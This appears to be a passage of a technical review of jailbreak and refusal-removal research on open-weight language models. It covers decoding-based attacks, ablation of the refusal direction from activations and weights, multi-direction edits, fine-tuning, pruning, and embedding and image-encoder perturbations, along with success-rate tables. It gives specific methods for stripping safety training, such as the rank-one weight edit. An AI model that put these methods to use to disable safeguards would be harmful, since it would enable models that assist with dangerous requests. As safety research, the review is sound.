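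Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own activations when a reply turns harmful. They stopped weak-to-strong jailbreaking completely but made no difference to emulated disalignment. This follows from the formula, since weak-to-strong jailbreaking has to draw its text from the defended model. Emulated disalignment draws its text from the base model, which has no circuit breakers, and uses the defended model only to decide what to avoid. So the last column doesn't really measure attacks on the aligned models. Wang and colleagues add that many attackers won't have the base model.

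On Qwen2.5-1.5B, emulated disalignment made the replies less harmful than no attack. The aligned version already answered many of the requests, so the difference between it and the base model may reflect conversational ability more than safety. Reversing that difference would then mostly lower the quality of the replies. This is a guess, since Wang and colleagues don't explain the result.

Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, tested weak-to-strong jailbreaking on larger and more recent models. They also gave a theoretical reason why it should work. Suppose the small unsafe model gives accurate probabilities for what an unaligned model would write next, and the small safe model correctly predicts the large model's output on average. Then the basic formula with $\lambda=1$ brings the large model closer to its behaviour before alignment. The expected improvement in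 its log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, is at least

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{unsafe}} \,\|\, p_{\text{safe}})$$

No other rule can guarantee more under those assumptions. Real models satisfy them only roughly, and the guarantee weakens as the errors grow.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with more extensive safety training, resisted the basic attack. With a 20-billion-parameter helper pair, the success rate stayed below 30% on both sets of requests. This is partly because the formula can amplify noise in very small probabilities. If a token has a probability of one in ten million under the safe model and one in a hundred thousand under the unsafe one, the formula multiplies its weight by 100, although both numbers are mostly noise. Liu and colleagues avoided this in 2021 by first discarding the target's least likely tokens.

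Lu and colleagues instead changed the rule to lower probabilities by multiplying and raise them by adding. This version succeeded on gpt-oss-120b about as often as the small unsafe helper did by itself, so adding the large model benefits an attacker who has that helper only if it improves the answers.

A separate test suggests that they can be. Lu and colleagues took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to refuse mathematics questions, and steered it with two 8-billion-parameter models, one of which had the same training. Mathematics has right answers, so they could measure how much of the large model's ability came through:

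| Problems | Small helper alone | Steered large model | Large model before refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, medium difficulty | 37% | 56% | 52% |
| Competition, hardest | 10% | 26% | 22% |

The steered model did far better than its helper and about as well as the original large model. But the conditions were favourable, because the small and large models had learned to refuse in the same way, so their refusals could almost cancel. On gpt-oss-120b, the 20-billion-parameter model may have been a poorer guide to how the larger one refuses.

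## Which changes inside the network remove refusal?

In many open-weight chat models, most refusals depend on a single direction in the model's activations. Subtracting that direction while the model runs makes it answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Building the subtraction into the weights makes the change permanent. Unlike with attacks on decoding, the model still generates every word of its reply itself. It's less clear whether one direction fully explains refusal, and some newer models have kept refusing after this kind of edit.

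### The residual stream

Each position in the text has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, which starts as the token's embedding. A layer doesn't replace this vector but adds to it twice, first through attention and then through the operation that reworks each position by itself, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP):

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

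Every layer reads from the same stream and adds to it, so what an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless one of them cancels it. The stream has a few thousand coordinates (1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B). Concepts tend to correspond to *directions* in this space better than to single coordinates. If $r$ is a vector of length 1, the dot product $r \cdot x$ measures how much of the activation $x$ lies along $r$.

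### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran each model on harmful and harmless requests and averaged the activations for each kind, at a point where the model had read the whole request but not yet begun its reply. The *refusal direction* is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

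$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Averaging mostly cancels out the topics of individual requests and keeps what the harmful ones have in common. Each layer yields a slightly different direction, so Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests.

To remove the direction from an activation, they subtracted the part of it that lies along $r$:

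$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x)$$

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates, with $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 1)$. The dot product is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so the part of $x$ along $r$ is $2r = (1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting it leaves $x' = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose dot product with $r$ is zero. The subtraction doesn't change anything at right angles to $r$, which in a real model covers thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and every position, so no later layer could reintroduce the direction.

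They tested this on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals in every model, and a separate classifier labeled many of the new replies unsafe.

In the reverse test, Arditi and colleagues gave the models 100 harmless requests and added the full difference $d$ to the activations at one layer, which moves a typical harmless activation to where a typical harmful one would be. The models began refusing. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and said that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two tests show that the direction causes refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

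The direction also seems to matter in unedited models. In Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests normally produced a strong signal along $r$. Adding a string of odd characters that jailbreaks the model cut the signal to about the level of a harmless request, while adding random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the string. This part of the study covered only one model and one string, but it suggests that some prompt attacks suppress the same signal.

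### Writing the change into the weights

Subtracting a direction during every run requires special software. Arditi and colleagues showed that a permanent edit has exactly the same effect. Whenever a component adds something to the residual stream, it does so by multiplying some internal vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. They replaced each such matrix with

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top} W$$

The edited component adds $W'a = Wa - r\,(r \cdot Wa)$, its old contribution without the part along $r$. In the two-coordinate example, a component that used to add $(2, 1)$ now adds $(0.8, -0.6)$. If the embeddings are edited the same way, the stream starts with no part along $r$ and no layer adds one, so there is nothing to subtract. People who publish edited models call this kind of edit *abliteration*.

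The edit is mathematically small because $r\,r^{\top}W$ has rank one, meaning that every column is a multiple of $r$. But it usually changes almost every number in every matrix that writes to the residual stream. The refusal direction is a single direction in the activations, and the weights that produce it are spread across the network.

### When the system prompt still matters

Arditi and colleagues also measured attack success on 159 harmful requests from a standard test set. They tested the edited models with and without each model's default system prompt. For comparison, the table includes the unedited models with the system prompt.

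| Model | Unedited | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt protected Llama 2 considerably but made little difference to Qwen. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines while Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that this difference in wording doesn't fully explain the gap. The two families may also differ in how closely they follow system prompts in general.

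Anyone who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the last column is the better guide to what an attacker could do. The middle column is more useful for understanding the mechanism, because it shows that written instructions could still keep Llama 2 from giving harmful answers after the direction was removed. At least in that family, something other than the direction can also prevent such answers.

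### Why would refusal gather in one direction?

A model handles harmful requests in the same way even though they cover many subjects. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces this to the repetitive openings of the refusals in training data.

When a model learns to begin a refusal with token $t$, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the final vector $h$ is

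$$g = \sum_v P(v)\,u_v - u_t$$

where $u_v$ is the vector that the model compares with $h$ to get the logit of token $v$. Training moves $h$ against this gradient, and so towards $u_t$. If every refusal in the data starts with the same word, every harmful request gets a push towards the same vector, whatever its subject.

Labunets uses the *stable rank* to measure how concentrated these pushes are. It is roughly the number of directions that share the variation in a set of vectors. For the opening tokens, it equals 1 divided by the fraction of refusals that start with the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token, about 1.4 if 70% do, and 4 if refusals are split equally among four tokens.

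The experiments used OLMo-2 1B, a small model whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. The base model rarely refused, and removing the direction had almost no effect on it. Removing the direction reduced refusals after the imitation stage, and reduced them more after the later stages. The stable rank of the refusal activations was only about 1 to 3, in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

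Labunets then taught the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different opening tokens. At the point where each version refused about 60% of the questions, removing one direction had less effect on the versions with more varied openings. This supports the explanation, and varying the openings might also help to harden models. But the result comes from one very small model, and Labunets didn't test an attacker who removes several directions. The explanation is probably incomplete, since Li and Liu found that some base models lean slightly towards refusing before any safety training.

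### Is it really one direction?

Comparing the averages of two groups of activations gives only one direction, so this method can't reveal a second. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead. Removing a candidate direction had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones, and adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests.

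They found whole regions of such directions, which they call *concept cones*. A cone consists of every combination of a few perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with weights that aren't negative:

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}$$

leaving out the zero vector. With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and any arrow within that quarter should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions sampled from a cone worked poorly, especially in small models. In Gemma-2-2B, the benefit levelled off at four dimensions.

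Perpendicular refusal directions can belong to the same mechanism. Removing one leaves the other untouched at that moment, but the next layer might use the first to compute the second. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed either of two perpendicular refusal directions, the signal along the other also changed in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, in which removing one direction must leave the signal along the other unchanged at every layer.

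Several directions nearly met this test and still controlled refusal, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the difference of averages. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but it calls for some caution because all the directions were optimised for the same example answers and refusals, which Wollschläger and colleagues had produced with the original direction.

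Removing several directions can be much more effective than removing one. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing the difference of averages from Qwen2.5 7B raised the attack success rate from 1% to 65%, while removing five directions found by a different method raised it to 96%. The choice of directions also matters, because removing five from a search for cones raised the rate to only 72%. Removing random directions didn't reduce refusals except in the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, where the success rate rose from 22% to 45%, so some of the apparent effect of any edit to that model could come from general disruption.

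#### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, for example because they lack the information, can't do the task, or treat a harmless question as a harmful one. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees). Directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to directions for unclear or impossible requests.

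Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often Gemma refused. At the strengths Joad and colleagues reported, it refused at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The directions also produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones at lower strengths, so they didn't look alike merely because refusal was close to 100%. The style of refusal did differ. One direction produced moral disapproval, another produced short expressions of confusion, and another produced refusals emphasizing that the model wasn't human.

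Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of more interpretable features. The 11 kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, and each also had some of its own. Adding any of the directions activates the shared core.

The effects of removing a direction were less uniform. On a pool of requests that the models had refused, removing the direction from one general safety dataset turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds turned 70% to 87% into answers. The paper also reports that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% to 14% result if the pool contained many requests refused for safety reasons.

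These results conflict less than they seem to. If several signals can each cause a refusal, adding any one of them is enough, but removing one leaves the others in place. Yet the averaged direction is a single direction, and it removed most refusals. One direction can therefore be enough for most practical purposes without fully describing how the model refuses.

### Recognising harm and refusing to help

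Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction they found might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Comparing harmful with harmless requests doesn't separate these possibilities, because a well-aligned model detects the harm and prepares to refuse at nearly the same time.

A later study by Zhao and colleagues (2025; not the group behind weak-to-strong jailbreaking), as described in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The harmfulness signal appeared at the end of the user's request, and the refusal signal appeared at the tokens between the request and the reply. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that a similar structure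 appears in five model families.

If the signals are separate, a model can register harm and still answer. This appears to happen in some languages. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, translated 385 harmful requests into 17 languages and tested three models. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 8% of the requests in English and other languages with abundant training data, but over 70% in languages with less, from Turkish to Yoruba. In the middle of that range, for languages such as Hindi and Swahili, a simple classifier could still tell harmful from harmless requests well from the activations. Ifebi and colleagues model refusal as a threshold, so that the model refuses only when

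$$r \cdot x > \tau$$

In those languages, the activations contained the harmful content, but too little of it lay along $r$ to cross the threshold $\tau$. In the languages with the least data, such as Yoruba and Zulu, the harm signal itself was weak. Kwon's prefilling tests gave a similar result in English. In both cases, a classifier's success shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

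Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, weakened two directions at once, one that they identified with detecting harm and another with carrying out a refusal. They reached success rates of up to 97.88% on models such as Llama 2. The attack is strong, but it is weaker evidence that the two directions do what their labels say. Both came from comparing harmful with harmless requests, and the refusal direction differed mainly in using pairs with nearly identical wording. Neither direction came from comparing requests that the model refused with requests that it answered.

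### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. The developer of a newer editing method has claimed that removing a direction increasingly fails on recent models. Richard Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) tested this claim by editing an older and a newer model from each of several families and asking them 972 harmful questions.

The table gives the share of questions that each model still refused. The one-direction edit here is a refined version that leaves intact the part of the direction also found in harmless requests and preserves the scale of the weights. The optimised edit adjusts each chosen matrix so that harmful requests produce outputs more like those of harmless ones, without assuming any direction.

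| Older → newer model | Unedited | One-direction edit | Optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 3.9% → 14.0% | 6.1% → 40.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 45.2% → 40.4% | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 3.6% → 65.0% | 13.3% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 6.9% → 4.0% | 4.9% → 4.2% |

Newer models are not consistently more resistant. Olmo became much harder to edit by removing a direction but no harder with the optimised edit. The newer Gemma lost almost all its refusals under the optimised edit, and Mistral Small hardly changed. A simpler one-direction edit did worse on every newer model, leaving between 28.5% and 90.1% of the questions refused, and it failed completely on Gemma 4.

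Young ran each edit on these models only once. Repeated runs on two smaller models varied by about 9 percentage points, and only Olmo's increase under one-direction edits clearly exceeded this variation in every analysis. The results also depended on the source of the questions. The newer Gemma's refusal rate, averaged over the direction-based methods, was 49 points higher than the older one's on requests for malicious code but 7 points lower on the public test sets.

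Part of the apparent resistance comes from the network's design, not from safety training. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each component's output before adding it to the stream, multiplying every coordinate by its own factor. As a result, editing the weights no longer has exactly the same effect as removing the direction. Take the vector $(0.8, -0.6)$ from the earlier example, whose dot product with $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ is 0. If the factors are 1 and 2, it becomes $(0.8, -1.2)$, whose dot product with $r$ is $-0.48$, so it again contains some of the direction. When Young corrected for this, refusals fell by a further 20 points on Gemma 4 and 7.5 on Olmo 3.1. Most of Olmo's resistance remained, and the cause is still unknown. Later layers might compensate for what the edit removes, or refusal might involve more directions than in the older model, but Young measured neither.

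The figures also depend on how hard the attacker tries. Young gave every edit the same number of attempts and allowed only a small change in how the model began its replies to harmless requests. Some edited models that others had already published refused much less often. For Olmo 3.1, one such model had a refusal rate of 0.7%, compared with 10.8% for Young's best version. A high figure in the table therefore doesn't show that a model can resist editing, because it reflects only one method with a fixed budget.

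### Fine-tuning

The older way to remove refusal is to continue training the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Gradient descent then changes whichever weights make those answers more likely. Arditi and colleagues note that this requires a set of harmful answers, whereas finding the refusal direction requires only requests. They estimate that editing a 70-billion-parameter model using that direction costs under $5. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, even when all the training examples are harmless.

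Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini this way on mostly harmless data with some disguised harmful examples. The share of unsafe answers to undisguised harmful requests rose from 0% to 13.3%. This increase is much smaller than attackers can achieve with open-weight models, but it happened despite OpenAI's safety checks on fine-tuning.

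### Does safety sit in a small part of the weights?

Retraining can remove refusal while changing only a small part of the network. In *NeuRel-Attack*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2025) found neurons (the individual units inside a layer) that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests, then retrained only those neurons in four 7-billion-parameter models. The attack succeeded on 96% of requests on average, compared with about 88% for ordinary fine-tuning and 20% for asking without an attack. Training that disrupted the models' old responses without teaching new ones succeeded on 9% to 44%.

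Changing those neurons is enough to remove refusal, but that doesn't prove refusal was located there, because fine-tuning can teach a network to work around a mechanism somewhere else. Retraining an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would be a useful comparison. If that removed refusal equally well, the selected neurons would have no special role.

Deleting weights without retraining is a more direct test, since it teaches the model nothing new. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) identified regions of Llama 2 chat models that mattered for safety but not for general usefulness. These made up about 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the ranks when each matrix is split into rank-one pieces. Removing them destroyed the models' safety but left them useful. For a matrix of rank 4,000, 2.5% is 100 pieces, far more than the single piece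 that Arditi and colleagues subtracted. The two results are compatible because many pieces of the weights can contribute to one direction in the stream.

#### Experts

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain a set of alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The layer then adds a weighted sum of their outputs:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

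where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. If only a few experts wrote the refusal signal, changing the router to avoid them could suppress refusals without touching the experts themselves. If many experts wrote it, an attacker would have to edit all of them, which the formula for $W'$ allows because they all add to the same stream. Having experts doesn't make a model immune to editing. GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model, and the edited version that Struppek and colleagues tested answered nearly every harmful request. That result doesn't reveal whether its refusals came from a few experts or from many.

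#### Flipped memory bits

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, often 16, and certain hardware faults can flip a bit while the model is in memory. An attacker who could cause such faults could change a weight without permission to edit the model's file. The effect depends on which bit flips. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit changes a weight by less than 1%, flipping the first reverses its sign, and flipping one of the others can multiply a small weight by $2^{128}$, which would probably wreck the model.

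Suppose a flip changes the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix by $\delta$. The amount that the matrix writes along the refusal direction then changes by

$$r_i\,\delta\,a_j$$

where $r_i$ and $a_j$ are single coordinates of the direction and of the matrix's input. With thousands of coordinates, $r_i$ is usually small, so one moderate flip will rarely change the refusal signal much by this route. A flip in an early layer could have a larger indirect effect through everything computed after it. The finding that safety depends on about 3% of the weights might seem to make such attacks easy, but 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model is still 210 million weights.

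## Can changing how the input is encoded have the same effect?

Changing how the input is encoded can have the same effect, at least in small open-weight models. A language model computes with vectors and will process any vector of the right length, even one that no word or picture could produce. Safety training uses only the vectors that ordinary inputs produce. When researchers altered the input vectors without changing the request, several models answered requests they normally refused. The results for text are strong, but those for images come from a few older models, and it is harder to tell how much changing the vectors contributed.

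### How a picture reaches the language model

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. An image encoder first turns the picture into a set of vectors. A small projection network converts these into vectors like the ones that stand for words, and the language model reads both kinds together. In LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model that many researchers have studied, the encoder has 24 layers and the language model is a 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. If $e_L$ is the output of encoder layer $L$, $\mathcal{P}$ is the projection and $e_T$ holds the embeddings of the text, the model draws its reply from

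$$y \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid \mathcal{P}(e_L),\, e_T)$$

LLaVA-1.5 uses the output of the second-to-last layer. Every layer's output has the same dimensions, so the program runs without errors if another layer's output is used instead. But the projection and the language model have learned to process only the second-to-last layer's output.

The same is true of safety training. Reward training scores only replies the model wrote after reading $\mathcal{P}(e_L)$, so its objective doesn't constrain what the model does with $\mathcal{P}(e_l)$ for a different layer $l$. Whether the model still refuses depends on how well the training generalises. The training might generalise easily if the harmful request is in the text, because the text embeddings haven't changed.

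### Taking the picture from an earlier layer

Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision in *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024). They paired harmful written requests with harmless pictures, such as a city skyline, and passed the output of different image encoder layers to the language model. In their examples, all three models refused with the usual layer and gave harmful replies with some earlier ones.

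Their main measure was the share of replies that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled harmful. Three volunteers also rated 200 replies each without knowing which layer had produced them, and they agreed closely with one another. These are the average rates for LLaVA-1.5 on two sets of requests:

| Encoder layers | Custom set, Llama Guard | Custom set, people | AdvBench, Llama Guard | AdvBench, people |
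|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4% | 29.5% | 83.3% | 39.7% |
| 9–16 | 70.0% | 55.1% | 53.5% | 83.3% |
| 17–24 | 48.5% | 66.0% | 51.2% | 64.4% |

Llama Guard rated the earliest layers the most dangerous, while the volunteers rated them the least dangerous. The volunteers were probably more accurate. Bachu and colleagues note that the earliest layers sometimes led to incomplete or incoherent replies, and that Llama Guard once labelled a single Cyrillic letter unsafe. The model also answered only 25% of ordinary questions about pictures correctly with layers 1–8, compared with 47% with layers 9–16 and 74% with layers 17–24.

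These averages don't show how much harm changing the layer adds, because the last group includes the layer that LLaVA-1.5 normally uses. The custom set also has only ten requests, each paired with ten pictures. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, is weakly aligned. In JailbreakRadar, a version of it answered about half of the questions without any attack.

Bachu and colleagues tested a remedy in which they repeated the reward training using another layer's output as the input. They tried it only on LLaVA-1.5. Averaged over all layers, Llama Guard's rate fell from 65% to 38% on the custom set, from 63% to 42% on AdvBench, and from 51% to 11% on a third set that resembled the training data more closely. The volunteers' average on the custom set fell from 50% to 17%. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures barely changed, and the model didn't refuse more harmless requests.

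This fits the idea that the original training had not covered these inputs, but it doesn't prove it, because the study didn't give the model the same amount of extra training on its usual layer, which might also have lowered the rates. The method also works on only one layer at a time, and Bachu and colleagues leave covering all layers at once to future work. They present their finding as a blind spot in safety training, not as a new attack. Developers have begun to combine features from several encoder layers to make models faster or more accurate, and they could create the same blind spot by accident.

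### A skip connection inside the language model

Nandi, Joshi and Chakraborty (2025), in *Innocence in the Crossfire*, also studied vision-language models, but they left the image encoder alone. They added a link between two layers of the language model, so that a later layer $j$ received a small extra copy of what an earlier layer $i$ had computed. If $a^{(l)}$ is what attention adds to the residual stream in layer $l$, the link changes layer $j$'s contribution to

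$$a^{(j)} + \lambda\, a^{(i)}$$

and it does the same for the MLP. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the link. This is really a change to the activations, and it belongs here only because the researchers were trying to disturb how the model tells harmful inputs from harmless ones.

They chose the two layers by plotting activations in two dimensions. With text alone, harmful and harmless requests formed separate clusters after a few layers. When they added pictures, the clusters they compared overlapped, and they concluded that mixing text and pictures disrupts the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The plots are weak evidence for this, because both clusters in the mixed tests contained the same kind of question and differed only in their pictures. The overlap may just mean that the text affected the activations more than the pictures did.

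The tests used 100 harmful questions and three models: LLaVA-1.5, a version of LLaVA-1.6 built on Mistral 7B, and MiniGPT-4. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase and a small version of Llama Guard classified it as unsafe. With a harmless picture and no other help, the link raised the success rate from 21% to 30% on LLaVA-1.5, from 9% to 36% on LLaVA-1.6, and from 25% to 31% on MiniGPT-4.

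The paper's headline gains are 18, 55 and 26 percentage points, but each is the best of 36 combinations of picture and prompt. Averaged over all 36, the gains are about 3, 22 and 4 points, and in some combinations the link lowered the success rate by as much as 14 points. The effect is large and fairly consistent only in LLaVA-1.6. Nandi and colleagues tested no remedy. They also didn't test a link between two arbitrary layers, so the choice of layers may not matter.

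### Vectors that no word has

Text has a similar gap, because the embedding table has one vector per token and almost all of the space between those vectors is empty.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, kept the weights frozen and added a few extra vectors $e$ after the embeddings of the request, $E(x)$. They used gradients to adjust these vectors until the model was likely to begin its reply with a chosen agreeable opening $y$:

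$$\min_{e}\; -\log P\big(y \mid E(x),\, e\big)$$

GCG solves a similar problem with real tokens, so it has to search through combinations of them. Optimizing vectors is far easier because they can change continuously in whatever direction helps. On average, the model began to agree after only nine steps.

The attack succeeded on 99.4% to 100% of requests to four 7-billion-parameter models. These figures come from keyword matching, which counted a success if any reply generated during the attack contained no refusal phrase. Counting only the first reply that began as intended lowered the rate to 68.5% in one case. Schwinn and colleagues also trained a single set of vectors on 130 requests and tried it on 390 others. It worked on 93.6% of them, compared with 88.8% for fine-tuning Llama 2 to remove its refusals. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct.

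One of their tests compares encoding with decoding on the same task. The model was a copy of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and it correctly answered only 3.6% of 55 questions about them. The best embedding attack raised this to 30.9%, close to the original model's 34.5%. Drawing 100 replies per question with looser sampling settings reached 27.8%, so the embedding attack recovered only slightly more of what the model had supposedly forgotten. Combining the two methods reached 38.2%. Both methods had many chances to hit on the right answer.

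#### Changing the words' own vectors

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, changed the vectors of the request's existing words without adding anything to the request. They compared this method with the attack from *Soft Prompt Threats* on the 520 AdvBench requests. They scored replies by keywords and also by two language models, which both had to rate a reply harmful for it to count.

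| Model | Added vectors, keywords | Added vectors, judges | Altered words, keywords | Altered words, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 70% | 46% | 71% | 79% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41% | 49% | 60% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19% | 18% | 39% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 18% | 88% | 76% |

The earlier attack looks much weaker here than in the original tests. Keyword matching overcounted its successes on Llama-3.2-3B, where most of the replies without a refusal phrase weren't harmful. For altered words on Qwen3-4B, it undercounted successes because many harmful replies contained a refusal phrase. On HarmBench, a second set of requests, the judges found that altering the words succeeded on only 38% to 50% of requests.

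Li and colleagues' altered vectors stayed so close to the originals that replacing each one with the nearest vector in the embedding table recovered the exact original request on all four models. A filter that reads the prompt as text can't detect the alteration, which happens after the text becomes vectors. The filter can still read the request, which is as openly harmful as before, and another filter could check the reply. But a person who runs the model on their own computer can choose not to use any filter.

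These attacks need white-box access for a similar reason. A commercial service takes text from its customers and looks up the embeddings in a table itself, so no prompt can produce a vector that isn't in that table. An attacker also can't simply reuse vectors found on an open-weight model because, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) points out, different models have different embedding spaces.

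### Random noise

In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the embeddings of the request, whereas the methods above search for vectors that work. They let the model reply as usual and tried again with fresh noise if it refused. They tested six models on 100 harmful requests, labelled the replies with a language model and checked by hand every reply it labelled unsafe.

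| Model | Answered without noise, 20 tries | Answered with noise, 20 tries | Average tries needed with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 93% | 9.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 100% | 1.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 100% | 1.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 100% | 1.6 |

The last two models hardly refused anything, so their results are not very informative. The first three are much more informative because both methods had the same number of tries, so repeated sampling alone can't explain a rise from 8% to 100%. Qwen2.5-1.5B also answered the remaining seven requests after up to 160 tries.

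The standard for success was fairly loose, since it included partial answers and replies that repeated harmful text in a loop. Some of the requests that succeeded only with this method were mild, such as one for a program that recommends shares. Dubey and colleagues chose the amount of noise for each model by testing several levels on a sample of harmful requests. Too little noise had no effect, and too much produced nonsense or replies in the wrong language, much as a very high temperature does.

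For three of the models, the noise was more than twice as large as the embeddings, yet the replies still addressed the request. Dubey and colleagues don't explain this, but geometry may be part of the reason. Random noise spreads over every dimension, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions, noise twice as long as a word's vector typically adds only about $2/\sqrt{4096}$, or 3%, of that vector's length along any one direction. Each word is therefore still easy to identify. It remains unclear why the noise disrupts refusal so much more than comprehension.

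### Is this the same weakness?

Attacks on decoding don't change how the model represents the request. In Kwon's prefilling tests, the model's activations still represented the request as harmful while the model answered it. Attacks on the encoding act earlier, changing the information the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

The two kinds of attack still overlap, because Schwinn and colleagues and Li and colleagues also exploited the shallow alignment that makes prefilling work. Their methods aim for an agreeable opening, but change the input until the model is likely to write that opening itself. On Llama 2, aiming for the opening alone got Li and colleagues past the refusal phrases on 22% of requests. Further rounds that aimed for a longer stretch of the reply raised this to 60%, although those rounds also gave the attack more tries.

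This explanation fits random noise and early image layers less well, because nobody chose an opening in those tests. A better explanation is that safety training never covered such inputs. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, found a related gap in six leading vision-language models without modifying their internals. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 40.9% of harmful requests encoded as pictures, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text code. They conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to images.

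An input that training didn't cover can still closely resemble a normal one. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks almost always succeeded against every defence tested, and that the successful vectors had nearly the same length and direction as the originals. Training on more normal text would not obviously help, because these vectors are already very close to it.

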